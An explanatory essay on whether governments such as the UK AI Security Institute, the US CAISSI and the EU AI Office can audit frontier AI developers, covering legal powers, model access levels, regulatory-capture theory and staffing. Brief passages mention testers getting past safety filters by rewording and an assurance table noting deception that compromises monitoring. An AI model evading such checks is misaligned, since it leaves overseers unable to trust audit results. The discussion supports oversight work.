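# Can governments audit frontier AI developers when they depend on the industry's expertise, data and computing power?

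## What is a government audit of an AI developer, and what does it take?

A government audit of an AI developer is an independent check, by a public body or on its behalf, of the company's AI models, practices and claims against a stated standard, using information the company does not publish. Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. People use these models to write software, do research and run other programs, but the same abilities can help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that tests such models. The companies these bodies check hold much of what the bodies need to do the job.

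Suppose a developer announces that its new model is safe to release because it cannot give an amateur useful help in attacking a hospital's computers, and because filters block anyone who asks for such help. An official at the EU AI Office in Brussels has to decide whether these claims are true. The Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to act through the Office to demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

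The official starts by requesting documents. Under the Act's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), in Springlex's copy, the Commission may ask for documentation the developer already has to keep and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards, but both the dialogue and the documents provide the company's own account of itself.

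If the account does not settle the matter, the Office may test the model after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's published text, also lets it test the model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a request for access can cover queries through a programming interface, the source code, the weights (the numbers, set in training, that make up the model), the machines that host the model, and every kind of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the service and have the company switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did. The official's team turns off the filters and gives the model a series of break-in exercises, then turns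 the filters back on and tries to get past them.

Good results would not fully establish the claim, because the filters protect a hospital only if the company runs them on every version it supplies and nobody can steal the weights and run the model without them. So the official also has to examine security, past incidents and the record of who approved the release, and talk to staff. The European powers are less explicit about these checks. Article 92 is about evaluating a model, and officials would learn about the company's internal procedures mainly from documents and the dialogue with the company.

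Suppose the team finds that a simple rewording defeats the filters. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission can then fine the company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In an urgent case, it may order interim measures before it opens proceedings, based on an initial finding of infringement. These measures can include keeping the model off the market.

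The British and American government bodies that test AI models cannot compel developers to cooperate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after release. It has no statutory powers over developers and depends on their cooperation for early access. Its American counterpart, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a testing center in the Commerce Department that was called CAISI until 2026. It works through voluntary agreements.

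### Audit, evaluation, inspection, certification

The Brussels official did several things that writers on the subject often treat as one. The break-in exercises were an evaluation, meaning a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A visit to the company's data center to examine machines and records and question the people there would be an inspection. The audit is the whole process, which ends in a judgment on whether the claim is true and the developer meets the standard. In certification, someone also vouches for that judgment to outsiders, such as the hospital, who then rely on it without seeing the evidence.

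*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an audit from lesser checks by the auditor's "deep, secure access to non-public information". Under that definition, testing a public chatbot is not an audit, however clever the test. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses the word far more loosely, to cover evaluations, inspections and monitoring. It usefully divides the work into developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. Different people can do each task. For example, a government official could adopt the company's own test, have outside experts run it, and only judge the results.

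Certificates are awkward for AI systems because the systems keep changing. A certificate may mean little once the company connects the model to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers, and to lapse when any of these changes materially. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an organisation that no longer meets the requirements after a change must seek an amendment to its approval. But AI developers change their systems much more often, and experts have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new check.

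The standard is also unfinished. CAISSI is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on NIST's draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. Uplift is the quantity at issue in the hospital claim.

### A model and the company behind it

Testing a model thoroughly is not enough, because an auditor can still make what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, which are mistakes of taking a part for the whole. A developer rarely has just one model. It keeps research versions, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an official may clear the flagship while something riskier runs elsewhere. Settings also change, and a relaxed filter threshold can invalidate last month's result even though the model is the same. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still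 do harm inside a program that strings many of its actions together. A company can also guard its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed, and thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

An official who examines only the model can also judge the company too harshly, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

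Claims about the company, such as "we ran these tests before release", may be easier to check than claims about its model, such as "the model cannot do this". The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, describes current techniques for reading a model's inner workings as inadequate for reliable verification, and many properties of models are hard to verify directly even for the people who built them. The board is more hopeful that outsiders can verify, now or in the near future, how much computing power a developer uses and what for, where its training data came from, and whether it followed its declared safety procedures.

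How much the official can conclude depends on how hard the audit looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the auditor does | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Spends a few weeks querying one system, with some internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Spends months on internal records and staff interviews, and repeats a sample of the company's own tests | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
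| 3, high | Watches continuously for years, with full access to the models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Assumes that the company may be cheating, and verifies down to the hardware | Wholly new ways of evading the checks |

In January 2026 they considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. At the first level, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The auditor could honestly report, for example, that three weeks of queries turned up no evidence that the model gives useful help with attacks, which is a much weaker finding than "safe to release".

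### What each level of model access adds

Model access is what an auditor may use or see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) ranks levels of access by depth.

At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees nothing before release and tests the product that customers get. These tests show how the finished service behaves, but its filters hide what the underlying model could do, and limits on the number of queries may rule out a statistically sound result. Customers are also already exposed to any danger by the time the auditor can test for it.

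**Black-box access** lets the auditor send queries before release and read the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before answering. Some developers also supply a version without safety training, or turn the filters off. The auditor can then learn whether the model is unable to help with the attack or just refuses to. The official needs to know which, because someone may later find a way past the refusals.

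Queries are a poor way to find rare behavior, however. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. The chance of seeing no dangerous answers in *n* independent tries is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, so a team that makes 1,000 queries will miss the behavior about 90 percent of the time. It would need roughly 30,000 queries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

**Grey-box access** gives the auditor partial access to the model's inner workings. The auditor can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, and use these probabilities to estimate how likely a particular dangerous answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the auditor chooses. This can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't.

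**White-box access** is full access to the model's internal signals as it runs, and to the gradients, which show how a change in each weight would change the output. The auditor can alter those signals and train the model toward any objective. This can expose dangerous abilities or hidden tendencies that question-and-answer testing misses. It also carries the greatest risk of leaking secrets, although the weights can stay on the developer's servers.

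Charnock and colleagues separately consider two other factors, the information the company gives the auditor about the model and the time the auditor has. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, including AISI, had less than a week.

Readers of access agreements should check how each one defines terms such as "grey-box". In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, "grey-box" access covers the logs, prompts and settings of a running service, but not the model's internals. The paper treats an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator.

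### The five inputs

An audit requires five inputs, and the Brussels official had all of them. Removing them one at a time shows what each contributes.

*Legal authority* is the right to demand information and to act on it. Governments can test models without it. Brundage and colleagues credit AISI and CAISI with finding problems before release that developers then fixed. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers frequently gave it models with the safeguards reduced or removed. But an official without legal authority sees only the models that the company chooses to show, and if testers find that the filters are useless, the company can release the model anyway.

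*Expertise* is the skill to design tests and interpret their results. If the official's team had the model's weights, a generous computing budget and full legal powers under the AI Act, but nobody who knew how attackers work, it would ask clumsy questions, the model would fail the exercises, and the company's claim would look true. Charnock and colleagues warn that results from queries are sensitive to how the evaluator tries to elicit an ability. A weak team's report on a dangerous model can look the same as a report on a harmless one, so it matters a great deal whether governments can hire strong teams.

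Auditors also need *model access and information*. Even a skilled team that can use only the public product will mostly record the model's refusals, and it won't know whether the company's own testers saw something worse. OpenAI once assured METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is better than no information, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

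*Compute* is the specialised chips and machine time that the tests run on. Thirty thousand queries take little machine time if each is a single question, and far more if each is a break-in attempt lasting hours. A team short of machine time might make only 300 attempts instead of 30,000 and report that it found nothing. If the team runs the tests on the company's machines, the company controls the speed and may be able to watch, which is why the EU has rules on throughput and logs.

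*Independence* is freedom from anyone with a stake in the result. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider shared ownership, management and staff, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Governments can have a stake too. Two former officials said that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and even a correct finding about the filters can't help the hospital if no one shares it. Critics fear that someone could alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money.

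An auditor with more of one input can need less of another. For instance, access to the model's probabilities cuts the number of queries needed to find a rare answer. But those probabilities help much less with a break-in attempt of several hundred steps, and they don't help a team that does not know which answers to look for. Nor can more computing power make a company respond to an auditor's requests.

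The inputs also differ in where a state can get them. Legal authority has to come from the state, even if private auditors do some of the work. Independence cannot come from the company under audit. The model remains the developer's property, so auditors have to get access from the developer, whether the law requires it or the company agrees to it. A government can build its own expertise and compute or use the industry's, which is quicker. Which inputs must a state own, and which can it borrow from the industry without letting the industry influence the audit's findings?

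## What makes a regulator depend on the industry it oversees?

Political scientists studied what a state can safely borrow from an industry long before AI developers existed. They looked at farming, banking, water supply and the early computer industry, and many started from state capacity, a state's ability to carry out its decisions.

In a 1984 essay, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with anyone outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across the whole territory. An absolute monarch could have a subject executed at will but could hardly have run a modern income tax, because nobody at court knew what people earned. Ministers in a modern democracy have to bargain over almost everything, but the tax office knows most people's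 wages.

A tax office knows what workers earn because employers report their wages. Infrastructural power, a state's practical ability to carry out its decisions, often runs through private organisations in this way, so a regulator isn't necessarily weak just because it uses the industry's records. The tax office can also compare the employer's figures with the worker's own return and send an inspector to check the books. Even if an AI agency has the legal right to demand a model's weights, its infrastructural power depends on whether its staff can learn anything from them and would notice if the developer had sent the wrong ones.

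An industry's technical prospects are harder to report and check than its wages. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans compared how Brazil, India and South Korea tried to build their own computer industries. Officials needed to know what local firms could make, what they could learn to make and which of their promises to believe. Most of that knowledge was inside the firms, so officials needed close, regular ties to them. But an official who owes the job to a patron, or hopes for a better one at a company, will use those ties to hand out favors. Evans argued that close ties help only when the bureaucracy is coherent enough to pursue its own goals, with merit-based recruitment, long careers and loyalty among colleagues. He called the combination of close ties and a coherent bureaucracy embedded autonomy. Korea came closest to it, while Brazil and India had some of its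 elements.

Evans mostly wrote about states that wanted their firms to grow, as the firms did. An auditor may have to report something that costs the firm money, so the firm has less reason to be frank with it. Evans also noticed that success can undo the arrangement, because firms that grow strong with the state's help then need it less. His last chapter looked at Austria and the Indian state of Kerala, where governments had close ties to organised workers as well as to business. Ties to organised workers give an auditor a second source of information about what happens inside a firm.

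### Why whole states are neither strong nor weak

Many scholars have ranked countries by the strength of their states. Peter Katzenstein suggested in 1978 that strong states such as France and Japan could pursue a coherent set of aims, while the weaker structures of the United States left its governments open to pressure from interest groups (summarised in Spencer, Murtha and Lenway, 2005, *How Governments Matter to New Industry Creation*).

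In *Strong States and Weak States* (1989), the Canadian political scientists Michael Atkinson and William Coleman objected to the ranking because a single state may be able and willing to intervene in one sector but not in another. They wanted scholars to study particular agencies and the groups those agencies deal with. A team led by Stephen Wilks and Maurice Wright had evidence for this from several European industries, where it found little correlation between how much a government intervened in a sector and whether scholars classed that state as interventionist.

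In a chapter of *Policy Networks* (Marin and Mayntz, 1991), Coleman found that in both Canada and the United States an expert, centralised and autonomous agency set monetary policy with minimal input from private interests. That similarity would be hard to predict from the two states as wholes, because Canada concentrates authority in its cabinet while the American constitution disperses it. The countries did differ in how the central bank dealt with the government. The governor of the Bank of Canada settled differences with the finance minister in private, at meetings the law required, while American central bankers and administrations kept in touch informally and sometimes quarrelled in public.

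National institutions still matter, as Atkinson and Coleman themselves came to argue. Their 1992 article discussed research on policy networks, the lasting relations through which agencies, firms and experts make policy in a field. The main faults of this research, they wrote, were that it neglected national institutions, had trouble with policy that crosses borders, and explained policy change poorly.

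### Six kinds of network

Atkinson and Coleman's 1989 scheme starts from the state's capacity in a given sector and how well society, which in industrial policy mostly means business, has mobilised. State capacity includes both an agency's autonomy and the concentration of authority, and an agency can have one without the other. A farm ministry that makes every decision about farming but takes its aims from the farmers' union has concentrated authority but no autonomy. If ten independent-minded agencies can block one another, they have autonomy, but none has enough authority to decide alone.

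Business mobilisation includes how well an industry is organised as well as how many lobbyists it has. Sharaput (2010), in *Institutional Capacity, Policy Learning, and Path Dependency in the Canadian State*, explains it through a related typology that Coleman published with Grace Skogstad in 1990. A well-developed organisation can handle complex information and hold its members to their long-term interests when these conflict with their short-term ones. The table lists the six networks in simplified form, using Coleman and Skogstad's names.

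| Network | Agency's autonomy | Authority | Organised interests | How policy gets made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-directed | High | Concentrated | Weak | Officials set the aims and firms adjust |
| Concertation | High | Concentrated | One strong association | Agency and association work out policy together |
| Corporatist | High | Concentrated | Two or more strong groups with opposed interests | Officials broker a settlement between the groups |
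| Pressure pluralist | Fairly high | Dispersed | Many competing groups | Groups lobby from outside |
| Clientele pluralist | Low | Dispersed | A group with the information and expertise officials lack | Officials rely on the group and let it share in making policy |
| Parentela pluralist | Low | Exercised through a dominant party | Groups close to that party | Groups get their way through the party |

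The same strong trade association could appear in a concertation network or a clientele one, depending on whether the agency has aims of its own. An agency that does can use the association to collect data from its members and hold them to an agreement. If the agency has no aims, the association will supply them. Howlett (1995) reduces the scheme to whether interests have a central organisation and whether the state can develop policies independently of them. Knowing how the industry is organised is not enough to tell whether the regulator depends on it.

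Policies can also fail when they do not suit the network that has to carry them out. Atkinson and Coleman distinguish anticipatory industrial policy, which plans ahead for a sector, from reactive policy, which deals with problems as they come up. If a government promises to plan ten years ahead but its agency learns of each problem from the firm that has it, the agency will still be reactive. A rule that requires an AI regulator to catch dangerous abilities before release is also anticipatory, and it needs an agency that can discover problems before the developer reports them.

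The scheme assumes that a sector has boundaries and that its firms and agencies know who belongs to it. This assumption is a poor fit for AI, which every sector uses.

### What supports an agency's autonomy

A working paper on bureaucratic autonomy by Caughey and co-authors uses a demanding definition from the older literature on the state. An agency is autonomous if it forms its aims independently of the actors around it, its officials share those aims, and it can carry them out. An agency whose independent-minded experts disagree about its purpose would not qualify.

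The central banks Coleman studied show what can keep such an agency independent. The governor of the Bank of Canada served a seven-year term with legal protection like a judge's, and the Bank funded itself from the profits of its own operations. The finance minister could overrule it by formal directive, but none had done so in the 22 years the power had existed. In the United States, members of the Federal Reserve's central board served for 14 years, appointed their own key staff and did not submit a budget to the White House's budget office. Large financial firms gave both banks their impressions of the economy, but Coleman judged that the firms had neither the expertise nor the capacity to be strong advocates in monetary policy. A central bank also trades in the money markets, so it learns a good deal about them directly.

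These arrangements protected central banks from ministers much better than from commercial bankers. When Coleman wrote, commercial banks elected six of the nine directors of each American regional reserve bank. Those directors chose the regional bank's president, subject to the central board's approval, and regional presidents held five of the twelve seats on the committee that set monetary policy. The economist Harry Johnson complained in 1972 that an independent central bank gives the owners of money a special position in government. An AI agency could likewise be safe from political interference and still judge risk much as developers do.

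Atkinson and Coleman conducted 102 interviews in the Canadian federal government for a study they published in 1987. They found that many officials relied heavily on business for the information they needed in their work, and that officials were reluctant to change policy without business support, according to Bob Jessop's introduction to the Polish translation of their 1992 article (Atkinson and Coleman 2009, in *Sieci polityczne, wspólnoty polityczne oraz problemy związane z rządzeniem*). The interviews do not prove that the reliance caused the reluctance, since an official might also wait for business support because the minister wants it. Relations between officials and business also varied greatly by sector, which led Atkinson and Coleman to distrust labels for whole states.

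One of their conditions for autonomy is that an agency can generate its own information. The central banks and Evans's ministries suggest others: a legal mandate that firms cannot renegotiate, secure funding and terms of office, and staff whose careers and professional standards do not come from the industry. These help an agency resist pressure that it recognises, but it may need its own information to know that there is anything to resist. A bank inspector with a job for life who sees only the bank's own valuation of its loans can be incorruptible and still pass a bank that is about to fail.

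Early dependence also tends to last. Sharaput argues that agencies get better at what they already do and then keep doing it, even when the job has changed. An agency that has learned to regulate from company reports will have staff, forms and deadlines built around them. To build its own testing team, it would have to take money and people from a system that appears to work.

### Bargaining with firms

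Regulators and the industries they oversee depend on each other. In the 1980s, the British political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes developed power-dependence theory to explain relations between central and local government. Central government had money and legal authority, while councils had local knowledge and the staff who ran the schools. Neither could do much alone, so each used what it had to get its way while trying not to need the other too much. Other scholars have applied the theory to agencies and firms, which exchange money, authority, information and expertise.

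A government testing body with no legal powers has to bargain for early access to models. In return, it may be able to offer a developer knowledge of classified threats and the credibility of an official check. The more either side would lose if the other pulled out, the more dependent it is. If the developer can get an equally respected check elsewhere, the agency has less to bargain with, even though its staff, budget and skills haven't changed. If a law later requires an official check before release, the developer can no longer pull out.

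Marin and Mayntz describe policy networks similarly. Members depend on one another but are formally independent, nobody is simply in command, and some have far more power than others. Marin thinks "antagonistic cooperation" is usual, since members often want different things but still have to deal with one another.

Rhodes and Marsh, in *New Directions in The Study of Policy Networks*, place policy networks on a range from policy communities to issue networks. A policy community has very few members and deliberately excludes some groups. Its members meet often, share basic values and accept the results, and each has something to trade. In an issue network, many groups come and go, conflict is common, and some participants have so little to trade that the government merely consults them. Professional, intergovernmental and producer networks fall in between.

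An auditor could find uses for both closed communities and issue networks. In a closed community, a company engineer might tell an official over the phone about a fault that the engineer would never have put in a letter. But the community may exclude the people who would call the fault a scandal. An issue network includes them, but a firm that expects its disclosures to become public will disclose less.

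### Does the network explain anything?

Keith Dowding (1995), in *Model or Metaphor*, thought that this literature had mistaken a metaphor for a theory. Saying that farming has a closed policy community, for example, describes farmers' repeated success without explaining it, because the closure is part of what needs explaining. Dowding thought the explanation has to come from what each member of the network wants, what resources they have and how they bargain.

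Dowding tested this on the network scholars' own cases. One concerned sea walls on a small peninsula in southeast England. A local committee, made up entirely of people who had suffered in the 1953 floods, wanted the most comprehensive protection. The agriculture ministry and the regional water authority, which awarded the grants, preferred cheaper schemes. Scholars called this a professional network because the argument was about engineering. But Dowding concluded that knowledge was probably the least important resource in the dispute, since each side had experts ready to defend its scheme. The outcome depended more on money, legal rights and who could form a coalition.

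The sea-wall case implies, though Dowding did not spell this out, that an auditing agency can neutralise the firms' advantage in expertise by knowing enough to answer them, even if they still know more. Expertise gives one side power only when the other side lacks it. Once the agency can answer the firms, the argument moves to other things, such as who has the authority to decide.

A government can quickly end a group's dominance over policy, as Britain's did in health care. Doctors had long dominated health policy when Margaret Thatcher's government had a small team of ministers review the health service with minimal outside input. It then told the service to work out the details without questioning the framework. Richardson, in *Government, Interest Groups and Policy Change*, sees a wider pattern in the 1980s and 1990s, when some West European governments became readier to impose policy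 and interest groups learned to exploit the many openings for influence. He argues that network models had overemphasized stability. Dowding adds that a policy may achieve nothing if the government ignores the affected interests, because making a policy and implementing it are different jobs. Ministers had already had to backtrack somewhat on education.

David Marsh and Martin Smith defended the approach in 2000, replying that a network affects which resources count in bargaining and what its members come to want, and that the results of bargaining then change the network. Marin and Mayntz had started from a similar premise, that structured relationships explain more than individuals' attributes do. The dispute did not produce an agreed theory. In *Organizing Babylon*, Börzel found scholars divided over whether policy networks were a metaphor, a method, an analytical tool or a theory.

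Dowding has the stronger argument about labels, because the term "policy community" doesn't let anyone predict what an AI agency will find. But some facts about how the members of a network relate to each other do matter, and they are not facts about any single member. An agency might, for example, get all its information from three developers. If the three are rivals, each may tell the agency when another exaggerates. If they have agreed on a common way to report risk, the agency hears the same account three times and may mistake the repetition for confirmation. The agency's staff, budget and legal powers are the same in both cases, and perhaps each developer's knowledge is too.

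### Capture, shared outlook and incapacity

There are several reasons a regulator might approve an AI model whose safety filters do not work, and they call for different remedies. One is that the industry has captured the regulator, which is the explanation critics will probably give.

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture by interest in 1971. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. Regulation can keep competitors out, hold up prices or hamper a rival product, and in return the industry provides votes, campaign money and jobs. The firms have a lot at stake and are few enough to organise, while each member of the public loses too little to fight over it. As part of his evidence, Stigler related the weight limits that American states set for trucks to the strength of the interests for and against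 trucking, including the railroads. On this account, the regulator who approved the filters knew or suspected that they were bad but had a reason to approve them anyway.

An honest regulator could also have approved them if it had seen only the tests that the developer chose to send. Or the developer may have sent far too much. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for cases in which firms give an agency so much technical material that only those with the resources to read it all can take part. The regulator may also have seen everything and found the developer's reasoning natural, because the two had trained in the same places and admired the same people. The legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture, and traced it to the industry's prestige, regulators' personal relationships with people in the industry, and their sense of belonging to the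 same group.

A regulator may depend on the industry because nobody at the agency knows how to test a filter. This incapacity can happen without any influence from the industry. A ban on former officials taking jobs with developers might help against the kind of capture Stigler described, but it wouldn't help an agency that cannot hire engineers, and could make hiring harder.

Because these failures look alike from outside, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the economic historian David Moss set a high standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could disprove. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward what the industry wanted. Finally, they should show that the industry acted deliberately to cause this shift and that its action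 could plausibly have done so. It is not enough to show that a policy pleases the industry or that the head of the agency used to work there.

An agency might raise the level of danger at which a model needs extra safeguards after meeting with developers who had asked for the change. Despite how it looks, the change may serve the public as well as the industry if the developers brought good evidence that the old level caught harmless models. To prove capture, a critic would need an independent estimate of the right level and something like a record of the developers withholding results that favored the old one. Such selective disclosure could turn dependence on information into capture, because the firm would have acted on purpose. If the developers sent everything they had and the agency could not interpret it, Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture.

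The standard is strict enough to miss real cases. Firms rarely write down that they mean to mislead a regulator, and people disagree about what the public interest requires of a new technology. So a failure to prove capture is weak evidence that none occurred. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation.

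### What the theories predict about AI oversight

**An agency with no source of information of its own will adopt the industry's framing of risk.** It will test for the dangers developers already test for, use their thresholds and call the same risks unlikely. Agreement alone would not confirm this, since the developers may be right. A better test is how the agency responds when outside evidence later shows the developers to be wrong. If the prediction holds, a dependent agency will change its position only after the developers do, or when an accident forces it to. The prediction fails if agencies that rely on company data regularly identify serious dangers the companies left out, or if agencies with their own testers are no better at finding them.

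**Developers will restrict voluntary access as the findings become more damaging to them.** This follows from power-dependence. A developer benefits from a check that finds faults it can quietly fix, but loses from one that delays a release or alarms customers. A body without legal powers will therefore probably get less time or a narrower view after it publishes damaging results, or will learn not to publish them. If developers kept giving such a body deep access despite repeated damaging public findings, they would have some other reason to cooperate, perhaps fear of legislation or concern about the danger itself.

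**New legal powers will change little at an agency that lacks the staff and computing power to use them.** Mann's distinction implies that such an agency will request and receive more documents without finding many more faults. A good counterargument is that a company facing a fine may check its own models more carefully and disclose more problems, however weak the inspectors are, just as drivers slow down for a speed camera that might be empty. If problems came to light much faster after a change in the law, with no change in the agency's staff or computing power, that would suggest this prediction underestimates the threat of punishment.

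**Differences between agencies will matter more than differences between countries.** If Atkinson and Coleman are right, one government can have both a capable AI auditor and a helpless one, and two well-equipped agencies in very different countries should reach similar findings when they test the same model. Whether a government acts on those findings depends on how many other bodies have a say. It would count against Atkinson and Coleman if agencies with similar staff, information and access kept reaching technical conclusions that differed by country.

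## Do governments have the experts?

AISI, CAISSI and the EU AI Office employ very different numbers of people who can test a model and judge what a developer tells them.

| Body | All staff | Technical and safety staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | About 250 (August 2025) | More than 100 technical staff (July 2026) | £66 million in 2025/26; £60 million planned for 2026/27; another £120 million announced in October 2026 |
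| CAISSI (US) | Less than a third of AISI's (mid-2026) | — | $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| EU AI Office | 145 (July 2026) | 38 in AI safety; 34 in regulation and compliance (July 2026) | €46.5 million, probably start-up funding (autumn 2025) |

### What the figures count

News reports give conflicting figures for all three bodies, mostly because they count different things. A column in the Indian newspaper Mint, for example, credited AISI with £240 million from the British government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The government announced the £240 million in June 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, but the money is for later years. AISI's parent department then published plans for £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, which add up to the £240 million (DSIT, 2025).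 The department meant this to maintain AISI's current operations, but the drop from £66 million to £60 million was a small cut in cash, at a time when the models AISI tests kept improving.

In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gave no period for the spending. If AISI spends the money over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

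The American center got $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a higher figure of about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan that the center is spending over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for government technology projects. This difference explains why Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times the center's, while ABC News put it at about eight times. The lower figure is a better guide to how many permanent staff the center can afford, since the loan runs out. Transformer also reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as the center, which would mean the center had fewer than about 85 people.

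In July 2026 the EU AI Office had 38 people on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission had also proposed 38 new posts, which are easy to confuse with the existing 38 and depend on the EU's 2027 budget. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described an additional 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies, which sounds as if they were about to start. But the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 contract posts to fill during 2027, and reserved the right to postpone or cancel them.

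Other counts of the safety team are close to 38. Stan (2026) gave 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Before the new powers took effect, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that the team had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late September the New York Times put it at about 40 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The team has therefore hardly grown since the Commission gained the power to fine developers.

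### About one person for each company and risk

The safety team has to spread itself thinly across several leading developers and several kinds of risk. There is no official list of leading developers, but Soares names eight large companies in connection with the EU's code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The Commission's hiring notice lists four main areas of risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

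38 people ÷ 8 developers = 4.75 people per developer

4.75 ÷ 4 areas of risk ≈ 1.2 people per developer for each risk

Those 1.2 people have to read the developer's safety documents, design and run tests, follow incidents and prepare evidence that will withstand a legal challenge. The figure includes managers and administrators.

The Office does not have to divide the work this way. A biologist can write one set of questions and put it to all eight companies' models, and nine or ten people for each area of risk is a respectable team. But knowledge of a particular company is harder to share, because someone who learns how Google's internal approvals work learns little about Meta's. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. If it picked four, it would have 2.4 people per developer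 for each risk.

By the same calculation, AISI has just over three technical staff for each combination. It can also choose which developers to study, because no law requires it to supervise them all. However, many of its staff research safety methods rather than test models.

### Why the jobs are hard to fill

Pay is the obvious obstacle for a public auditor trying to hire engineers from large AI companies. In autumn 2025, the EU AI Office was advertising salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Technical workers at the top AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million a year, so even the best-paid of these jobs could mean a pay cut of nearly 90 percent. The office has little room to offer more because EU pay scales are rigid. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director,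 described a similar problem to Congress in July 2026, saying that people who can test models can easily make more money in the private sector.

An engineer willing to take a pay cut still has to get through the hiring process. Applicants for the 2026 posts have to register in an EU-wide recruitment database and separately tell the AI Office that they are interested. If the Office likes an application, it may invite the applicant to a computer-based multiple-choice test and an interview. In autumn 2025, Transformer found that the process was taking several months and that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. The first nine months are probation, according to the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a notice for a legal post in the same staff grade as the technology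 specialists.

A British engineer would be ineligible because the Commission hires only EU citizens for these posts. Candidates also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small, and that many of those people move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

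Transformer also reported pressure to balance hiring among the EU's 27 nationalities. This seems to be a political preference rather than a quota. The 2026 notice encourages applications from 14 underrepresented countries, including Germany, Poland and Sweden, but says the Commission will hire on merit and reserve no posts for any nationality.

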